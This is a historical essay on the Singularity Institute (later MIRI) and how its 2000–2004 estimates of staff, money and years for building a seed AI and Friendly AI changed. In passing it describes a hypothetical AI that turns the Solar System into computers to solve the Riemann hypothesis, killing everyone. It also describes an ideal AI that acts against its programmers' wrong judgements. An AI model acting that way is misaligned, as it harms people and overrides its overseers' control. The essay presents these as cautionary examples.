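# Early Singularity Institute estimates of the people and time needed for Friendly AI

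## The Singularity Institute, seed AI and Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that set out in 2000 to build a machine that would be more intelligent than any human and good for humanity. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013. Between those years, its leaders, especially co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, published effort estimates, which were stated or implied claims about the people, money, years and prior knowledge the job would take. The estimates changed a great deal. Yudkowsky first wanted an open-source industry, then a private team of programmers. Later the Institute looked for a handful of exceptional mathematicians, and by 2013 it was doing research with no stated end date.

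### The Institute from 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky, who was twenty, founded the Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on Form 990, the annual return for American charities, for the years 2000 to 2006.

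When the Singularity Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the first AI to surpass human beings. "Singularity" has several meanings; the Institute used it to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, as its newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004) explained.

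It is less certain that the institute used the word "Friendly" in its first months. In its current account of its history, MIRI says that the founders aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky recognized sometime between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI might not share human values. A charity files its return after the year ends, so a form for 2000 may well use wording adopted in 2001.

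The Institute had little organisation to lead at first. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the tax forms, shows that it paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2006, when it began to report salaries. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the Institute needed an executive director, and Tyler Emerson took the post in March 2004. Under Emerson the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area and started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became director of research in 2007. Emerson left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar was president from February 2009 until 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November. Yudkowsky held none of these posts and signed his papers as a research fellow, but many of the estimates are his.

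The Institute's mission changed in the meantime. Timelines Wiki gives the 2007 wording as "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", so the goal was still to build the system. From 2010 the Institute wanted "to develop the theory and particulars" of such a system and to foster a community of researchers. In the 2013 version, the main aim is for smarter-than-human intelligence to have a positive impact, whoever makes it. Building one is the last activity listed, with the qualifier "as necessary". The mission changed in the same direction as the estimates, although a mission statement does not itself estimate effort.

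The sale of the Summit prompted the Institute to change its name on 30 January 2013. Singularity University, a separate organisation that teaches people about new technology, had bought the Summit the month before, and as part of the deal the Institute agreed to give up a name that people kept confusing with the buyer's. MIRI (2013) added that the new name suited its "shifting priorities toward more technical research". By then the Institute had passed its training in rational thinking to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality. Older texts abbreviate the Institute's name as SIAI or, in the last years before the change, SI.

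### Seed AI

Yudkowsky claimed "seed AI" as his own term. In the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a seed AI as a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to develop nanotechnology, which he expected to supply "rapid infrastructure". In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that such a program could be "initially dumber than human".

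This made so large a goal seem achievable by so few people. People do all the design work in an ordinary engineering project, but in a seed AI project they do only the part that comes before the program can take over its own improvement. The human effort therefore depends on the point at which the program takes over, and hardly at all on how far beyond human ability it eventually goes.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that the handover could come early because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan a mind's parts together. Natural selection has no foresight, so every part of the brain had to be useful when it appeared. The human line evolved a great deal of specialised machinery before general intelligence, which arrived too recently for the rest of the brain to have adapted to it. Engineers could assemble a crude but complete mind, which he called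 "imbecilic", at an early stage and then use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. He also expected later progress to be fast. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the Institute's main safety document, Yudkowsky (2001) told designers to assume that the step to superintelligence might take weeks or hours, and said he thought an extremely rapid ascent was the most likely outcome anyway.

The argument does not yield a headcount, as Yudkowsky's writings show. In *The Plan to Singularity* he already believed in seed AI, but still held that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. By September 2000 he had added a note to the document saying that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible with fewer resources, and that a private team would now do the work. He had reduced his guess about the distance to the handover point without changing the concept,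 and nobody had a way to measure that distance. In 2002 he warned that "primitive" did not mean simple, and that even a mind far below the human level might need a tremendous amount of functional complexity.

Existing programs offered little support for an early handover to the AI. In 2000 Yudkowsky called Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, the best existing example of a seed AI. It had produced promising results in game-playing and circuit design. Two years later Yudkowsky conceded that those results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, and other programmers could not inspect the source code. Eurisko offers even less support for the argument's second requirement, that each improvement should make the next one possible, so that the process does not stop a little above where the programmers left it.

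### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make plans about the real world. The term refers to the system's outward behaviour, not to a copy of the human instinct for friendship. It also covers every later version of the system, however much it improves itself. Designers therefore cannot rely on the AI staying weak or believing something false, because neither condition will last in a program that keeps getting smarter.

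So the AI's goals have to survive the rewriting. MIRI has illustrated the point with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he judges the pill by his present wishes. For the same reason, an AI that judges each change to itself by its present goals should tend to keep them. But the AI must correctly foresee what each modification will do, and it may have to make a million of them in a row without a catastrophic one. The same mechanism would preserve bad goals as well as it preserves good ones. *Creating Friendly AI* therefore tells designers to assume they must "get it right the first time" and make no error from which they could not recover.

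In 2001 Yudkowsky thought programmers could meet this requirement without writing down what is good, so it would not add an enormous amount of work. He called the actual moral decisions "content" and treated content as open-ended, like the memories a person stores over a lifetime. The programmers' task was bounded: to design an architecture that could learn morality and would have learning it as a goal. A sound architecture would also let the AI correct its programmers' mistakes, which he thought they were nearly certain to make. As with seed AI, people would build the bounded part and the program would supply the rest. Much of the Institute's later history concerns how well people must understand the bounded part before it is safe to start building.

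### Dates, budgets and plans as claims

The years and numbers in these documents can be forecasts, deadlines or other kinds of claim. The best-known date in the early writings, 2010, is a deadline, meaning a time by which something must happen if people are to avoid some harm. Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" for a seed AI but the probable limit for finishing one before more destructive technologies arrived, by which he chiefly meant nanotechnological weapons. The fair test of this deadline is whether those weapons were on their way, not whether anyone had built a seed AI by 2010.

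In 2000, Yudkowsky described a likely staff for the future Institute. He allowed that it might be too small to meet the deadline, but thought it could probably finish the job given unlimited time. An organisation's budget and hiring targets are likewise no guarantee that the planned money and staff will be enough to finish the work, and a budget may reflect donors' generosity more than the size of the problem.

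*The Plan to Singularity* predates the Institute and presents only Yudkowsky's views. The Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, but he wrote it in the first person, and many of its expectations are clearly his own.

Some of the most important documents contain no date at all, only a design. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offer a way to treat these as estimates. They count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort such statements into four types:

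- timelines and outcomes, such as the year in which a machine will pass some test
- scenarios, in which certain conditions lead to certain results
- plans
- general claims about the field and its obstacles

They treat a plan as a conditional prediction that anyone who decides to carry it out will succeed. Publishing an architecture for a seed AI therefore means claiming that programmers who build what it describes will end up with a seed AI.

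A conditional prediction can be tested only by carrying out the plan. If the Institute never got the money and the team never formed, the absence of a seed AI in 2010 reveals little about whether the design would have worked. The Institute's early plans are still open to other criticisms. A plan that depends on money or people its author cannot get is a poor guide to action even if the conditional is true, and an author who drops a design before building it reveals something about his confidence in it.

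One famous plan that was tested is the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College studying artificial intelligence. They expected a significant advance on at least one of a list of problems that included the use of language and machines that improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues class the proposal as a plan based on expert judgement and find it surprisingly good for its time. The proposers were as expert as anyone alive and had broken the problem down well. An observer in 1955 would have had good reason to trust them, but they were badly wrong. According to the study, they went wrong because they understood certain concepts informally, could capture a little of that understanding in a formal model, and assumed that the rest would follow.

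The same study distinguishes "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that can be completed with enough effort and resources, and managers can often estimate it quite well. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. The study's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. No one can say how many mathematicians it will take to settle it, or how many years. An estimate of the people and years needed to build a seed AI is therefore informative to the extent that the remaining work is grind.

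Forecasts of when AI will arrive have shown little sign of insight. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 of them, made between 1950 and 2012, that two MIRI researchers had collected. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of about 26 years, with almost no difference between experts and non-experts. Over a third predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing.

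### The four positions

- **January 2000:** Yudkowsky proposes an open-source AI architecture and a commercial industry around it, leading to a seed AI.
- **2000 to 2004:** The Institute plans to have a small private team of programmers build the seed AI from a written design.
- **2005 to 2012:** Yudkowsky and the Institute look for a few exceptional mathematicians to solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone builds.
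- **2012 to 2013:** The Institute turns to foundational research, mathematical work on reasoning and goals with no stated end.

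## The January 2000 plan for open-source AI and a new industry

*The Plan to Singularity* is about as long as a short book and covers fundraising, publicity and patent law as well as AI. Yudkowsky (2000) announced it in a mailing-list post, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, and promised an estimate of "how much it will cost to get started". He wrote the plan partly to propose that someone create the Singularity Institute.

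### Why the plan needed an industry

Yudkowsky had already estimated the cost late in 1998, when he claimed that he could build a smarter-than-human intelligence for a sum starting at about a billion dollars. He had neither an organisation nor that much money at the time. Eugene Leitl, who was on the same mailing list, asked him how he would do it and on what schedule. Yudkowsky gave no schedule and replied that the price was a "Pure Intuitive figure". He had based it on the programmers and time he thought it would take to do everything in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his 1998 design for a seed AI.

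By January 2000, Yudkowsky wanted other people to do most of the work. He believed that a seed AI needed a tremendous amount of original programming and design. He thought earlier AI researchers had missed this because they planned for small projects and weak computers, and so adopted theories of thought under which such projects could succeed. A single team working alone, he believed, would use up its money writing and debugging a few simple algorithms and the tools for writing its tools.

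His remedy was to publish the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and improve for free, like the operating system Linux. Every bright idea costs a closed project money because its own programmers have to build it, but he argued that a good enough idea brings more programmers to an open project. He rejected venture capital for the same reason. An investor would probably insist on owning the design, and the project would then have ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers.

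Yudkowsky did not want to depend only on volunteers' enthusiasm, so he also wanted businesses to have a reason to use the AI long before it was intelligent. He proposed a programming tool that would at first help to find bugs and later become part of the programs themselves. People have a visual cortex for seeing but nothing comparable for source code, so he thought that even a limited AI specialised in code could help them a great deal. He put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so a large cut in the cost of software would give companies a motive to adopt the AI and then improve it. Their work would also advance the seed AI, because learning to understand other programs would help it learn to understand itself.

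The plan called for the work of a whole industry, and Yudkowsky did not try to estimate the total. His figures cover the Institute's share, which would be enough only if the industry appeared. That required an AI that companies found useful, which he had not yet built.

He had some doubts about the plan. One stage was a worldwide pool in which AIs would exchange the tricks they had learned, and he wondered whether they would find all the interesting ones in the first two days. He also expected it to be hard to keep an open research project on course when its members disagreed about how minds work. The Institute could not force anyone to adopt the versions that led towards a seed AI, since any dissatisfied group could take the code and start a rival project.

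Patents were another danger. An American patent lasted 20 years, so a company that patented an algorithm necessary for thought could block the project until after 2010. Yudkowsky proposed a licence that would require anyone who built on the AI core to let open-source projects use any resulting patents for free.

### The stages from Flare to Elisson

Yudkowsky worked out the stages backwards. He started from the seed AI in his 1998 design, which he called Elisson, and asked what would have to exist before anyone could build it. He arrived at fourteen stages, some of them optional. The main ones are:

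1. Flare Zero, the first version of a new programming language. Flare programs and their data would be in XML, a text format that is easy to extend with labels, so that a programmer or an AI could attach notes about what each part of a program does.
2. Aicore One, or "Chrystalyn", the first version of the open AI core. Programmers would extend it with "domdules" (domain modules), each of which lets the AI represent one subject, notice simple facts about it, relate them to its goals and invent designs. Someone who wanted software for cash-flow analysis would write a cash-flow domdule, and the core would supply the general reasoning. Yudkowsky hoped to exceed Eurisko, but this version could not redesign its own architecture or learn a new subject independently.
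3. Flare One and Flare Two. Flare One completes the language and adds AI to the programmer's editing tools if Aicore is ready. Flare Two builds the AI into the language itself.
4. Aicore Two, a major revision that includes the worldwide pool. Yudkowsky expected AI to become mainstream at about this point.
5. A self-optimizing compiler. Ordinary compilers translate the code that people write into instructions for a machine. This one would also translate machine instructions back into readable code and rewrite programs to run faster, including the AI's own.
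6. Aicore Three, in which domdules learn to connect with each other without human help and the AI starts to improve its own code. Yudkowsky thought this would probably yield superb optimisation but not the creativity that scientific research needs.
7. Elisson, a research project to turn the best available Aicore into a true seed AI.

If its own computers were too weak to run the finished program, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days for "a couple of million bucks", or wait for a better one. A few months earlier, in *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) had hoped to run a seed AI on 8 January 2008, using spare capacity donated by computer owners worldwide. He dropped that idea from the plan because such a public project would be an easy target for protest and regulation.

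Yudkowsky gave time estimates only for the beginning of the sequence, and introduced them as "wild guesses". He expected to need about a month to describe Flare well enough for someone else to lead its development. He then hoped for an open-source release in six months to a year, a version stable enough for AI work in one to two years, and a lasting community of users in one to three. Meanwhile he would design Aicore One himself, which he expected to take six months to a year if he also had duties at the Institute. The program would "do something cool" two to three years after he handed over Flare, and volunteers would need another year to make it fit for business. He did not expect many users for at least four years, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

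He allowed six years for everything after that because the first four years, counted from 2000, left six until the 2010 deadline. He supposed that an AI "gold rush" which had begun by the end of those four years could finish the work in time. Within the six years he gave only loose intervals, such as at least a year between Flare One and Flare Two. He thought a more detailed schedule would be pointless because he would almost certainly have to revise all of it. This is a reasonable view of research, but it leaves the hardest part of the plan, including Elisson, with no estimate except the time remaining before the deadline.

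### Staff and money

The Institute was to grow as money arrived, and Yudkowsky described what it could do at each level of funding. He warned that even the orders of magnitude were guesses, because he had found it very hard to learn what nonprofits cost to run. His main guide was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit that had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff members in 1999.

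| Funding | What the Institute would have | What Yudkowsky thought it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Nonprofit status and a board, with no other money | Apply for grants and accept donations |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers | The first few years of Flare and Aicore |
| About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers and central offices | As much of Flare and Aicore as necessary, given indefinite time, and at least a minimal Elisson project |
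| About $100 million to $1 billion or more | Large research and publicity programmes, possibly a supercomputer | The Singularity, perhaps in time for the deadline |

Yudkowsky's starting budget belongs to the second row. One developer would work on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore One. His best guess was that they needed about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. Dividing $300,000 between two developers over three years gives $50,000 per developer-year. This figure is not in the plan, and it leaves nothing for equipment or for the roughly $10,000 he expected in legal fees. With around $30,000, the pair could start work and hope for grants. If there was no money, he knew of at least three people who might help part-time.

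Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity was not "likely to happen with only two full-time programmers". He intended the first budget to produce something that other people would want to join, and to give the Institute the legal status it needed to raise more money. Once it had grants or a major sponsor, he expected the staff to grow to a couple of dozen, including publicists and a few researchers. He thought this group could probably reach the goal with unlimited time. More supporters would have to come through articles and websites, and he estimated that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one who would help.

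The top level of funding reaches a billion dollars, where his 1998 estimate started, so his estimate of the cost of moving quickly had not fallen much. The plan added a cheaper, slower route in which the Institute would pay for the core and the industry would pay for most of the rest.

### The 2010 deadline

Speed mattered because Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build things molecule by molecule, to arrive before AI. He compared the two using "CRNS time", short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first.

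He gave AI a CRNS date of 2020. For nanotechnology, he started from a 2015 prediction by Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularized the idea. After adjusting for recent progress, he estimated a 50% chance by 2012 and a 95% chance that the date would fall between 2002 and 2020. Further breakthroughs and investment announcements then persuaded him that the midpoint might be 2010 or earlier. By these estimates, nanotechnology would come about ten years before AI if nobody intervened.

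Yudkowsky feared that in those ten years powerful organisations would develop military uses of nanotechnology as fast as they could and immediately use them for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would not have them. He thought most people on Earth would probably become casualties, and saw "a significant probability" that humanity would die out. A smarter-than-human AI could prevent the catastrophe if it came first, which he thought was possible because people can invest in AI and accelerate it fairly easily. He ruled out mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, because its CRNS date was 2040 and it would be much harder to speed up.

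The argument relies on two guesses about dates and one about war. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos in detail, and that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology was likely to go through. He was also not firm about the 2010 deadline. He preferred 2005 as a target, and in one passage he worried that the deadline itself might be closer to 2005, adding that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

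He also planned for the possibility of missing it. He thought the best preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI that could run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. It would make up for being less intelligent than an ordinary seed AI by searching through far more options. The Institute could finish the design beforehand and run it as soon as the hardware existed. He also suggested early work on survival stations in space, so that some people would live through a war.

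In the plan, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology roughly even odds of arriving by 2010, with human extinction as one possible result. Some later readers have taken this for a prophecy. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile opinion piece in Truthdig, says he predicted that nanotechnology would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by that year. He did expect nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if it continued on its present course, and the plan's urgency depended on that forecast. If he had expected nanotechnology well after 2020, he would have expected AI to arrive first at its current rate of progress.

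The Institute soon published its own forecast on a web page, which *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes. The Institute estimated that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but called this only a guess and said that much depended on funding.

The deadline also affected how much attention Yudkowsky gave to the AI's goals. Of the kind of Singularity people would get, he wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." He wanted safeguards in the goal systems of Aicore Two and Aicore Three, but he did not make this work a separate stage or budget for it. He wanted the engineers who best understood the final AI to decide its goals, without interference from the Institute's board.

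### McCarthy's Einsteins

McCarthy, one of the four proposers of the Dartmouth study, once said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". The physicists stand for great discoveries, and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, stands for organised work on a huge scale. Yudkowsky did not know how much of the list remained after the work of Lenat, Douglas Hofstadter (whose group had written the program Copycat) and David Marr (who had studied vision). He hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan projects and, in place of the physicists, 1.0 Drexlers would be enough, and he aspired to be the Drexler himself.

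He also claimed that the plan did not rely on finding additional genius, because the things he already had specific ideas for doing were sufficient. He was confident partly because he regarded Eurisko as the only real attempt at a complete mind and thought it had done "pretty well", so he did not count the disappointments of other AI projects against his plan. He concluded from Lenat's papers that the main talent required was the ability to "grit your teeth" and write the features a program obviously needed, however much work that was. His best guess was that this is a programmer's skill. He believed that most of the remaining work was what Armstrong and colleagues later called grind.

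This claim is hard to reconcile with much of the plan. Yudkowsky also wrote that a smarter-than-human AI would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history, and that Elisson would need an immense amount of first-rate brainpower. Even for Aicore One, the simplest version, he expected further research discoveries and redesigns, and he doubted that an ordinary team could build it from his description. The claim makes most sense if he counted himself as the genius the project already had. He wanted to begin with Flare partly because a competent programmer could take it over, so that he would no longer be "the limiting factor". The Institute did launch a Flare project under another leader in July 2001, as Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *Fwd: flare announcement*, but Aicore had no such substitute for him.

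There was very little evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas were enough. He had more than half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he described Aicore One as "simply an idea" that needed at least a month of thought before it became a design. He expected to look back in five years and laugh at what he had written. If he turned out not to be sufficient, he could only suggest reaching as many people as possible and hoping that one of them had the necessary genius. He set the plan aside within the year in favour of a private team.

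## A small private team working from a written design, 2000 to 2004

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had reduced the fourteen stages from Flare to Elisson to three, and he expected a private research team to design them all. Most of the ideas behind the change appear in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He kept the old strategy as a "valid fallback plan" in case the problem proved harder than he now expected.

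He hoped to use fewer resources than the whole industry, but he had never worked out what the industry would cost, so that hope did not imply a team size or budget.

### The Beowulf claim

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim for the new approach in January 2001, on a mailing list whose members were discussing what might happen in 2008. He had once pictured the whole human race networking its computers to build the seed AI, but now wrote that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network". A Beowulf network, or cluster, is a group of ordinary computers connected to share one large calculation. A university department could assemble one from standard parts, so the project would not need donated computers around the world or a rented supercomputer.

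The claim relied on a lower estimate of the computing power that a mind needs. Yudkowsky put the speed of neurons at 200 cycles a second and argued that the brain compensates for this slowness by using huge numbers of them at once, mainly for work that is really a series of steps. A spreadsheet would also need massive parallel power, he wrote, if it had to run on a 200-hertz processor. A one-gigahertz chip, a good one at the time, takes five million steps in the time a neuron takes one, so it could do such work in sequence with far less hardware. He therefore lowered his estimate by "three or four orders of magnitude", which would reduce his earlier figure for human equivalence from 10¹⁷ operations per second to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

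This reasoning suits arithmetic better than vision, where the brain handles many parts of an image that are truly separate. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber who was not one of the Institute's founders, asked for evidence and preferably some peer review. Yudkowsky replied that his responsibility was to find the best argument he could and make his best guess from it, whether or not anyone had reviewed the argument. His guess concerned only the hardware, so even if it was right, a team with a fast enough cluster would still have to know what to run on it.

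Atkins also wanted to see the development, funding and staffing plans. Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. He had not claimed to have written it down, produced "an architectural sketch and incremental developmental pathway", raised money or hired anyone. He expected events to happen in this order:

1. The Institute receives tax-exempt status.
2. Yudkowsky makes the design detailed enough for highly intelligent engineers to start work on it.
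3. The Institute raises money from foundations or individuals, and finds engineers who are willing to join.
4. The engineers start work.

Yudkowsky used "myself" to refer to the design, not the labour. He believed he already had the main ideas a team would need. He wrote that the Institute would hire "some number" of engineers, and gave no date for any of the steps.

### The case for a small closed team

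Yudkowsky's view of the mind was the best reason to prefer a few people to many. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* described intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent parts that do specialised internal jobs. It compared these parts to the heart, since an animal without a heart cannot function at all, rather than merely hunting a little less well. If a mind is like this, its designers have to fit each part to the others, and they may have to change several parts at once to improve any of them. That requires people who understand the whole design, and a crowd of volunteers who each improve the piece that interests them would struggle to do it.

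Yudkowsky defended this view in July 2001, when a subscriber signing as "Reason" asked why the Institute had not started a project on SourceForge, a website for open-source software. Reason wondered what harm ten or twenty part-time people could do under the Institute's guidance. Yudkowsky replied that open-source methods work best when a scattered team can write code with only loose coordination, and that an AI, especially in its early phases, would probably need "a very tightly knit team".

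Reason then suggested the usual solution of completing most of the top-level design, dividing it into modules and subdividing those until each piece is small enough to code. This works when the designer can say in advance what each piece must do, which Yudkowsky did not think anyone could do for a mind. He expected the work to demand "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and thought the problem would expand as they tried to solve it. If a discovery about memory changes what the planning module has to do, the people working on the two modules must talk. The number of pairs who may need to talk rises from 45 in a team of ten to almost 500,000 among a thousand volunteers.

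He left some room for part-timers. If the team could isolate and clearly define a task, it could give the task to a loosely associated programmer, possibly a part-time volunteer, who would connect the result to the rest through an API (a fixed interface that lets programs work together without depending on each other's internal details). That programmer would still belong to the closed project.

Yudkowsky blamed the failure of larger and better-funded AI projects on "physics envy", the hope that a single simple principle would explain intelligence as an equation explains a physical process. He thought most AI researchers had tested one such idea at a time and discarded it when it fell short. They had treated even Eurisko as a failed hypothesis, in his view, when they could have reused its self-modifying rules as a tool. If he was right, the earlier failures were little evidence against a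 team that set out to build all the necessary parts together.

In its May 2004 bulletin, the Singularity Institute said AI was better suited to a small organisation than neuroelectronics, which connects brains to computers. It thought that a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI, that a serious AI project needed fewer resources to begin, and that partial successes would be more useful.

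The published edition of *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise for the Institute's work from two outsiders with relevant experience. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Eric Drexler credited the Institute with starting to fill one of the largest gaps in the picture of humanity's future. In these comments, neither man said whether programmers could build from the document.

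Someone who accepted all these arguments in 2001 could reasonably have thought that money was the main obstacle. The hardware was affordable, the AI would take over much of its own development, and Yudkowsky had already written hundreds of pages of theory.

The argument for a close-knit team weakens the argument for a written design. If every member has to be creative throughout, and the problem grows as they work, then much of the solution cannot be in the documents when the team starts. The argument also explains why a large team would have trouble, but it doesn't show that a small one would be enough. Building a mind might take more work than any closely coordinated group can do. Yudkowsky warned that there might be "a heckuva lot of coding" before a true general intelligence could say even "Hello world", the traditional output of a beginner's first program.

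### What the design documents contained

*Coding a Transhuman AI* 2 had persuaded Yudkowsky to change his plan. According to Timelines Wiki, he rushed out the first release on 18 May 2000 for a Foresight Institute gathering and published version 2.2 on 7 September. When Atkins challenged him four months later, he cited the difference between this version and the 1998 original as visible progress towards a "first line of code".

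He particularly recommended a section called "Time and Linearity", which he contrasted with the earlier sections. He pointed to it again when explaining how detailed the design had to be before engineers could begin. The other sections were evidently less detailed. He made the recommendation in the same message where he denied having produced an architectural sketch, so he did not regard the document as one.

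*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* followed in 2002 as a chapter for a book edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Yudkowsky announced a draft that April. He divided the mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

- code, which corresponds roughly to the brain's neural circuitry
- sensory modalities, such as vision
- concepts
- thoughts
- deliberation, which consists of sequences of thoughts

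He also ranked how well a mind's internal model can match the world. At the lowest rank, the model matches what the mind senses at the moment. A better model also predicts what the mind will sense next, and a still better one is reliable enough to guide a choice between actions. At the highest rank, the mind can imagine an outcome it wants and reason backwards to the actions that would produce it. A programmer could use this ranking to test a program, but would still need to find a way to write one that passed.

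Yudkowsky's example of face recognition shows how much remained open. Brain researchers had linked the ability to a particular area of the cortex, but evidence from people with brain damage suggested that the same area helps with fine visual expertise of every kind. A designer who left out face recognition because it seemed specific to human social life might therefore lose an ability that the AI needed. Yudkowsky thought early AI researchers had made a similar mistake on a larger scale when they tried to build intelligence without any senses. He advised designers to simplify the human plan only "with a healthy dose of anxiety", which is sensible but does not help them decide which parts they can omit.

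He argued that a project needed the right subsystems doing the right things in the right way, and that complexity alone would not produce intelligence. He mocked researchers who mistook a general fact about the brain for a design. Knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms, he wrote, does not tell you where to put them. His own five levels are much more informative, but they still describe what the parts of a mind do and leave the programmers to find out how the parts do it.

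The chapter comes closest to estimating the effort with a rule that the problem of AI is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even for people who have allowed for the rule. It resembles Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Nobody can turn such a rule into a schedule, because every corrected figure needs correcting again. But the rule suggests that Yudkowsky was coming to see the task as larger, two years after he had decided that a private team could manage it.

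### How far a programmer could get with *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI* was the longest of the three documents, at nearly 280 pages in MIRI's later edition. Almost 150 of those pages describe the design of what Yudkowsky called "Friendship systems", including a "flight recorder" in the AI's hardware and ways for the AI to detect its own mistakes. The section "The Actual Definition of Friendliness" takes up about three pages. Yudkowsky referred readers to a separate work, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for the theory of how the AI would think. The goal system was therefore a design for one part of a mind, and it depended on other parts that nobody had built.

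One of his examples shows where a programmer would have got stuck. He imagined a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road people should drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents because they value human life, but they disagree about the factual question of which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would share their goal, find out which side leads to fewer accidents and send the cars there.

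A programmer in 2001 could have coded this for a simulated town. The program needs a goal (few accidents), a list of possible actions (left or right) and a way to predict the result of each. If *a* stands for a side of the road, the program chooses the *a* with the smallest E(accidents | *a*), the expected number of accidents given that choice. It updates its predictions with new accident figures and may change sides. The programmer doesn't have to decide which side is safer, because that is a belief the program can test. Many arguments that look like disputes about values are also partly disputes about facts, and an AI can settle the factual part by itself.

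The simulation works because the programmer has reduced the goal to a number. A real controller that optimised only this number could score very well by banning cars. People would object because they also want to travel, but the programmer left that wish out of the program. Adding it would only reveal further omissions. Yudkowsky said he often summarised Friendliness as including "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He warned that he meant this summary to make sense to other humans, not to an early AI. A program would have to understand a good deal about people before it could tell whether a pain was involuntary.

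Yudkowsky discussed this kind of failure, using the example of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole Solar System into computers to do it, killing everyone. He pointed out that the story is alarming because the audience immediately recognises the result as unfriendly, a judgement that depends on complicated mental machinery. He argued that if programmers could build an AI that fully understood this machinery, they might not need to compromise over its design.

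That answer relies on the unfinished part of the AI to complete the goal system. It also explains how Yudkowsky could think Friendliness would add relatively little work. He wrote that a Friendly AI should not need explicit instructions for every possible situation, and that this was "a requirement of intelligence in general". A team building a general intelligence would therefore already be doing much of the work. But the programmers would still have to make the AI care about what people want, because it could understand this perfectly and still pursue something else. They would have to do this early, while the AI still understood very little.

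Yudkowsky set a still higher standard for a perfect Friendly AI, which would act correctly even if one of its programmers was wrong about the right action. A "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were wrong. If a later researcher published a better theory called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the truly perfect AI would redesign itself to match. To write such a program, the team would have to represent the right action separately from anything they had told the AI about it. Yudkowsky presented this as an ideal that real designs might have to depart from. But he wanted real Friendly AIs to take account of their programmers' intentions too, and in 2001 no programmer knew how to represent an intention so that a computer could reason about it reliably.

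So a competent programmer could have coded the part of the goal system that chooses between means, but could not have coded the ends. The Institute came to a similar view of *Creating Friendly AI*, which by May 2004 it was describing as "an informal precursor" to a formal theory it had not yet finished.

### The forecast of 2005 to 2020

On its website, the Institute gave 2008 or 2010 as the most likely dates for what it called its "final-stage AI", presumably the last of the three stages in Yudkowsky's new plan.

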